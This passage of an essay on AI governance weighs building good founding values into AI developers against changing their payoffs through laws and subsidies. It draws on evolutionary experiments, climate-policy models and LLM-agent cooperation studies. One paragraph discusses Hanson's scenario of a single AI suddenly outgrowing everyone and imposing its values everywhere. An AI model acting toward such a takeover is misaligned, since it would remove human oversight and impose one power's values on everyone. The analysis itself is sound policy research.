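A good start may fade as each generation of AI systems helps to build the next. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of losing the founding values, after which the chance of a good outcome falls back to the default of 30%. The chance that the values survive 20 generations is then 36%, and $a$ falls from 0.6 to about 0.41. At even odds, the payoff lever then needs an $f$ of 6% instead of 18%. This calculation applies best to flat ground or a very low peak, since competition at a higher peak would reverse small losses.

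A starting point also has to have predictable effects. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that an action can improve the far future only if its effects last and change the expected value of the future. The bacteria studied by Smith and colleagues show that an effect can last without being predictable. The researchers took four natural strains of *E. coli* and made four versions of each, one unaltered and three with a different helpful mutation, for a total of 16 founders. They then let 192 populations evolve in four environments for 2,000 generations. Distant ancestry and the recent mutations both affected fitness, but only the recent mutations did so in a predictable pattern. Similarly, a company's early history could matter a great deal even if nobody could work out in advance which history to aim for.

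MacAskill expects advanced AI to remove many causes of decay. For example, people could choose the preferences of the minds they create, and once they had invented nearly everything, new technology would stop disrupting old arrangements. The economist Robin Hanson doubts this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to an earlier version of the argument, Hanson writes that it depends on one power keeping its values stable, taking over and imposing those values everywhere. The only route that seems capable of producing such a power is a single AI suddenly outgrowing everyone else, which Hanson thinks is unlikely. He adds that even that power would meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years.

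Hanson's objection matters less for the next few decades. If a good starting point only has to last until a law or treaty is ready, it may need to survive just a handful of AI generations. With a 5% risk of failure per generation, it would have a 77% chance of surviving five.

Changed payoffs wear out too, because they depend on someone continuing to pay inspectors and defend the law. A law with a 2% chance each year of repeal or neglect has a 55% chance of surviving 30 years. An $f$ of 25% then falls to 14%, below the 18% needed at even odds.

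### Being wrong about what is good

People may also reward the wrong thing. Suppose the outcome they aim for has a 30% chance of being bad. If the payoff lever has worked fully, there is only one peak, and as with Bostrom's singleton, no rival is left to expose the mistake. In the most favourable case for the starting-point lever, people can always correct mistaken founding values but can never undo a mistaken change of payoffs. At even odds, the payoff lever then needs an $f$ of 27% instead of 18%, and more if a permanent mistake is worse than the ordinary bad outcome.

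Starting points can be just as hard to correct. MacAskill points out that moral progress may have depended on each generation growing up without fully inheriting its parents' views. The first people who can design their successors' minds might end that process and make the moral opinions of their own time permanent.

The risk of such a mistake is smaller if the payoff lever removes particular bad peaks and leaves several acceptable ones. For example, a penalty for releasing models without security tests doesn't determine which company wins or what its models are for. Bostrom's subsidy for eudaemonic minds carries more of this risk.

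### Whether a law is just another starting point

A law has to persist, just as a founding rule does, so the payoff lever may be only a starting point for governments instead of companies.

Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016) go further in *Laws and Authority*, arguing that a law by itself doesn't change anyone's payoffs. A thief goes to jail because police officers, judges and jailers behave in certain ways, and they could all behave in those ways without the law. They imagine a "Game of Life" that includes everyone and whose only rules are the laws of physics. Passing a law doesn't change what people in this game can do or what happens when they do it, so it can't create or remove a stable outcome. It can only change which of the existing outcomes people expect.

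They give examples of people's behaviour not matching the law. For many years Connecticut banned contraceptives while shops sold them openly. After the United States took California from Mexico, people there kept applying Mexican law for a long time, although it was no longer in force.

To see how this could work for AI, suppose an official who fines a powerful developer gains 3 if the courts support the fine and loses 2 if they don't. Enforcing the law is worthwhile only if the chance of support is above 40%. If judges support only the rules that officials regularly enforce, both enforcement and neglect are stable. A landscape with a single, bad peak for developers may then be part of a larger game that includes officials and judges and has two peaks.

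Some evidence supports this view. In an experiment on corruption, Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021), in *Republic of Beliefs*, varied what participants believed about the legal environment and concluded that introducing a law was not enough by itself to reach the desired outcome. McAdams and Nadler, in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, take a more moderate position, treating coordination as a third way in which laws affect behaviour, alongside punishment and people's respect for the law. Mailath and colleagues themselves accept that a law may change payoffs directly if people feel guilty about breaking it, but leave this out of their analysis.

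The objection is right that a law depends on its own starting conditions. The first few cases, the regulator's budget and the independence of the courts all affect $f$, so people who want to change payoffs have to get these right early.

The levers still differ in who has to follow through. A developer that keeps a burdensome promise falls behind its rivals. A regulator that enforces a rule on all of them doesn't lose customers, though its country may fall behind other countries. Some payoff levers also need very little coordination once they are in place. For example, an installed software fix keeps attackers out regardless of what people expect.

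### Using the levers in sequence

The two levers can be combined. Suppose that dividing the effort reduces $f$ from 25% to 15% and $a$ from 60% to 50%. The chance of a good outcome is then 15% with one bad peak and 57.5% with several. If the two cases are equally likely, the average is 36%, the same as for changing payoffs alone, but the largest regret falls from 12.5 percentage points to 10.

The order of the two strategies also matters. A good starting point may last long enough for governments to prepare a law, and the law may then be needed only until competition has moved to a better peak.

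*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), by Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, uses a model of climate policy to show when temporary measures are enough. In the model, an economy produces goods with clean or dirty technology. Researchers work on whichever they expect to be more profitable, and build on earlier advances in that technology. Better existing technology and a larger market draw them to the leading technology, while higher prices draw them to the lagging one. If clean and dirty products can easily replace each other, the leading technology attracts all the research and its lead keeps growing.

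Dirty technology starts ahead, and without intervention the result is environmental disaster. But a subsidy can redirect research to clean technology until clean technology is ahead, and researchers will then keep working on it without the subsidy.

Under the paper's formulas, the longer the government delays, the larger the subsidy has to be and the longer it has to last. Suppose dirty technology is twice as productive as clean technology, and whichever one researchers work on improves by 2% a year. Suppose also that machines account for a third of production costs and that the *elasticity of substitution* is 3, meaning that a 1% rise in one product's relative price reduces its relative use by about 3%. The government then has to raise the profits from clean research by at least 154% at first and keep up some subsidy for 36 years. If it waits ten years, the initial subsidy has to be at least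 230%, and the policy has to last 46 years.

With the same cost share, a temporary subsidy is enough only if the elasticity is at least 1.5. Between 1 and 1.5, the policy has to be permanent, because clean technology makes the whole economy grow and so increases demand for dirty products as well. Below 1, the two products are complements, and only an end to growth prevents disaster. Even when the elasticity is at least 1.5, the environment has to be in good enough condition to survive the transition.

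For AI, the counterpart of clean technology would be methods that make systems both more capable and easier to control. A temporary law could be enough if customers would willingly use these systems instead of others, and if each improvement in the methods made the next one more profitable. But if careful work always takes longer than careless work, as it does in the race game, developers will again gain an advantage by rushing as soon as the law lapses.

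The evidence on temporary measures is divided. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (2022), a review of later research, reports ample evidence that innovation responds to incentives such as higher fuel prices. But Davis and Weinstein conclude from the recovery of bombed Japanese industries that temporary measures of a realistic size are extremely unlikely to change which industries a city has. The air hub moved permanently, but only after four decades of division.

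An earlier version of the climate model is more encouraging about acting without a global treaty. In it, Acemoglu and colleagues find that regulation in the richer countries alone may prevent a global disaster if clean and dirty products are close enough substitutes. Regulation in only some countries would help with AI too, if careful methods spread to countries that don't require them.

Since delay is harmful and nobody knows the landscape, a first law should be easy to strengthen or correct. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends that policymakers be able to act early, expand their measures quickly and adjust them as conditions change.

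### How to tell which landscape AI competition has

Finding out would be valuable. In the example with $f$ at 25% and even odds, someone who knew the landscape before choosing a lever would raise the chance of a good outcome from 36% to 42.5%. These observations would help:

| Observation | If there is one peak | If there are several peaks | If the ground is flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies with different founding rules face the same payoffs for years** | Their practices converge | They settle into a few distinct types | They stay different or drift |
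| **A crisis pushes a company away from its usual practice** | It returns | It returns after a small push but perhaps not after a large one | It stays where the push left it |
| **A law changes behaviour and then lapses** | The old behaviour returns | The new behaviour may remain | The new behaviour remains for a while |
| **A company copies one practice from a more successful rival** | The practice usually helps | It may hurt unless the company copies others too | It makes little difference |
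| **AI agents compete from different starting mixes** | The same type wins from every mix | The winner depends on the mix, with a tipping point | Each type wins about as often as its starting share |

Davis and Weinstein used the effect of a crisis to test statistically whether there is one stable state or several. They compared each industry's change during the bombing with its change afterwards. If there is one stable state, an equal gain follows every loss, but if there are several, an equal gain follows only small losses.

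Suppose AI companies settle at spending either 20% or 5% of their computing power on safety research, with a tipping point at 10%. A company that falls from 20% to 17% later returns to 20%. One that falls to 8% keeps falling to 5%, and one that falls to 2% rises to 5%.

Even a recovery from a large shock doesn't prove that there is only one stable state. The model in *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* reproduces the recovery of central Hiroshima, but in that model the same physical damage could also have led to a second stable outcome in which the centre never recovers.

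Researchers can test AI agents much faster than they can test companies. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), language-model agents have cooperative, aggressive or neutral attitudes, and successful ones spread until one attitude takes over. If the landscape were flat, three attitudes with equal starting shares would each win a third of the runs. Cooperation won more often than either of the others in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. In one combination it won 70% of the 500 runs, which is evidence against a flat landscape in that case, but one starting mix isn't enough to tell how many peaks there are. The study also ran mixes in which one attitude began with two thirds of the population. If each attitude won far more than two thirds of the runs with that head start, there would probably be several peaks.

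In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents shared a natural resource and began with either altruistic or selfish norms. In a harsh environment, populations using some models tended to collapse early whichever norms they began with, which suggests a single bad outcome for those models.

Such tests need many starting points and some randomness. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) studied a game with a stable state in which everyone defects. In its equations, 38.6% of starting points led to that state, and the others led to cycles with a good deal of cooperation. But simulated populations with random variation consistently escaped the state when they started in it. The number of games agents play before results are compared can also matter. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*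 (2026), each agent plays only four games before users imitate the most successful ones, so luck strongly affects which agents are imitated. With many more games, selection would favour strategies that do well on average.

The evidence from the companies themselves is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic began with different rules about rivals, and both now have safety policies with exceptions for when a rival is careless. That looks like convergence on one peak, although they may have copied each other. Their governing structures remain different, which would fit either separate peaks or flat ground. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research could provide more evidence. If Anthropic drops the wait because rivals without one are gaining on it, that would suggest a slope towards haste. If it keeps the wait while its lead shrinks, observers would still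 need to know how much the wait was slowing it down.
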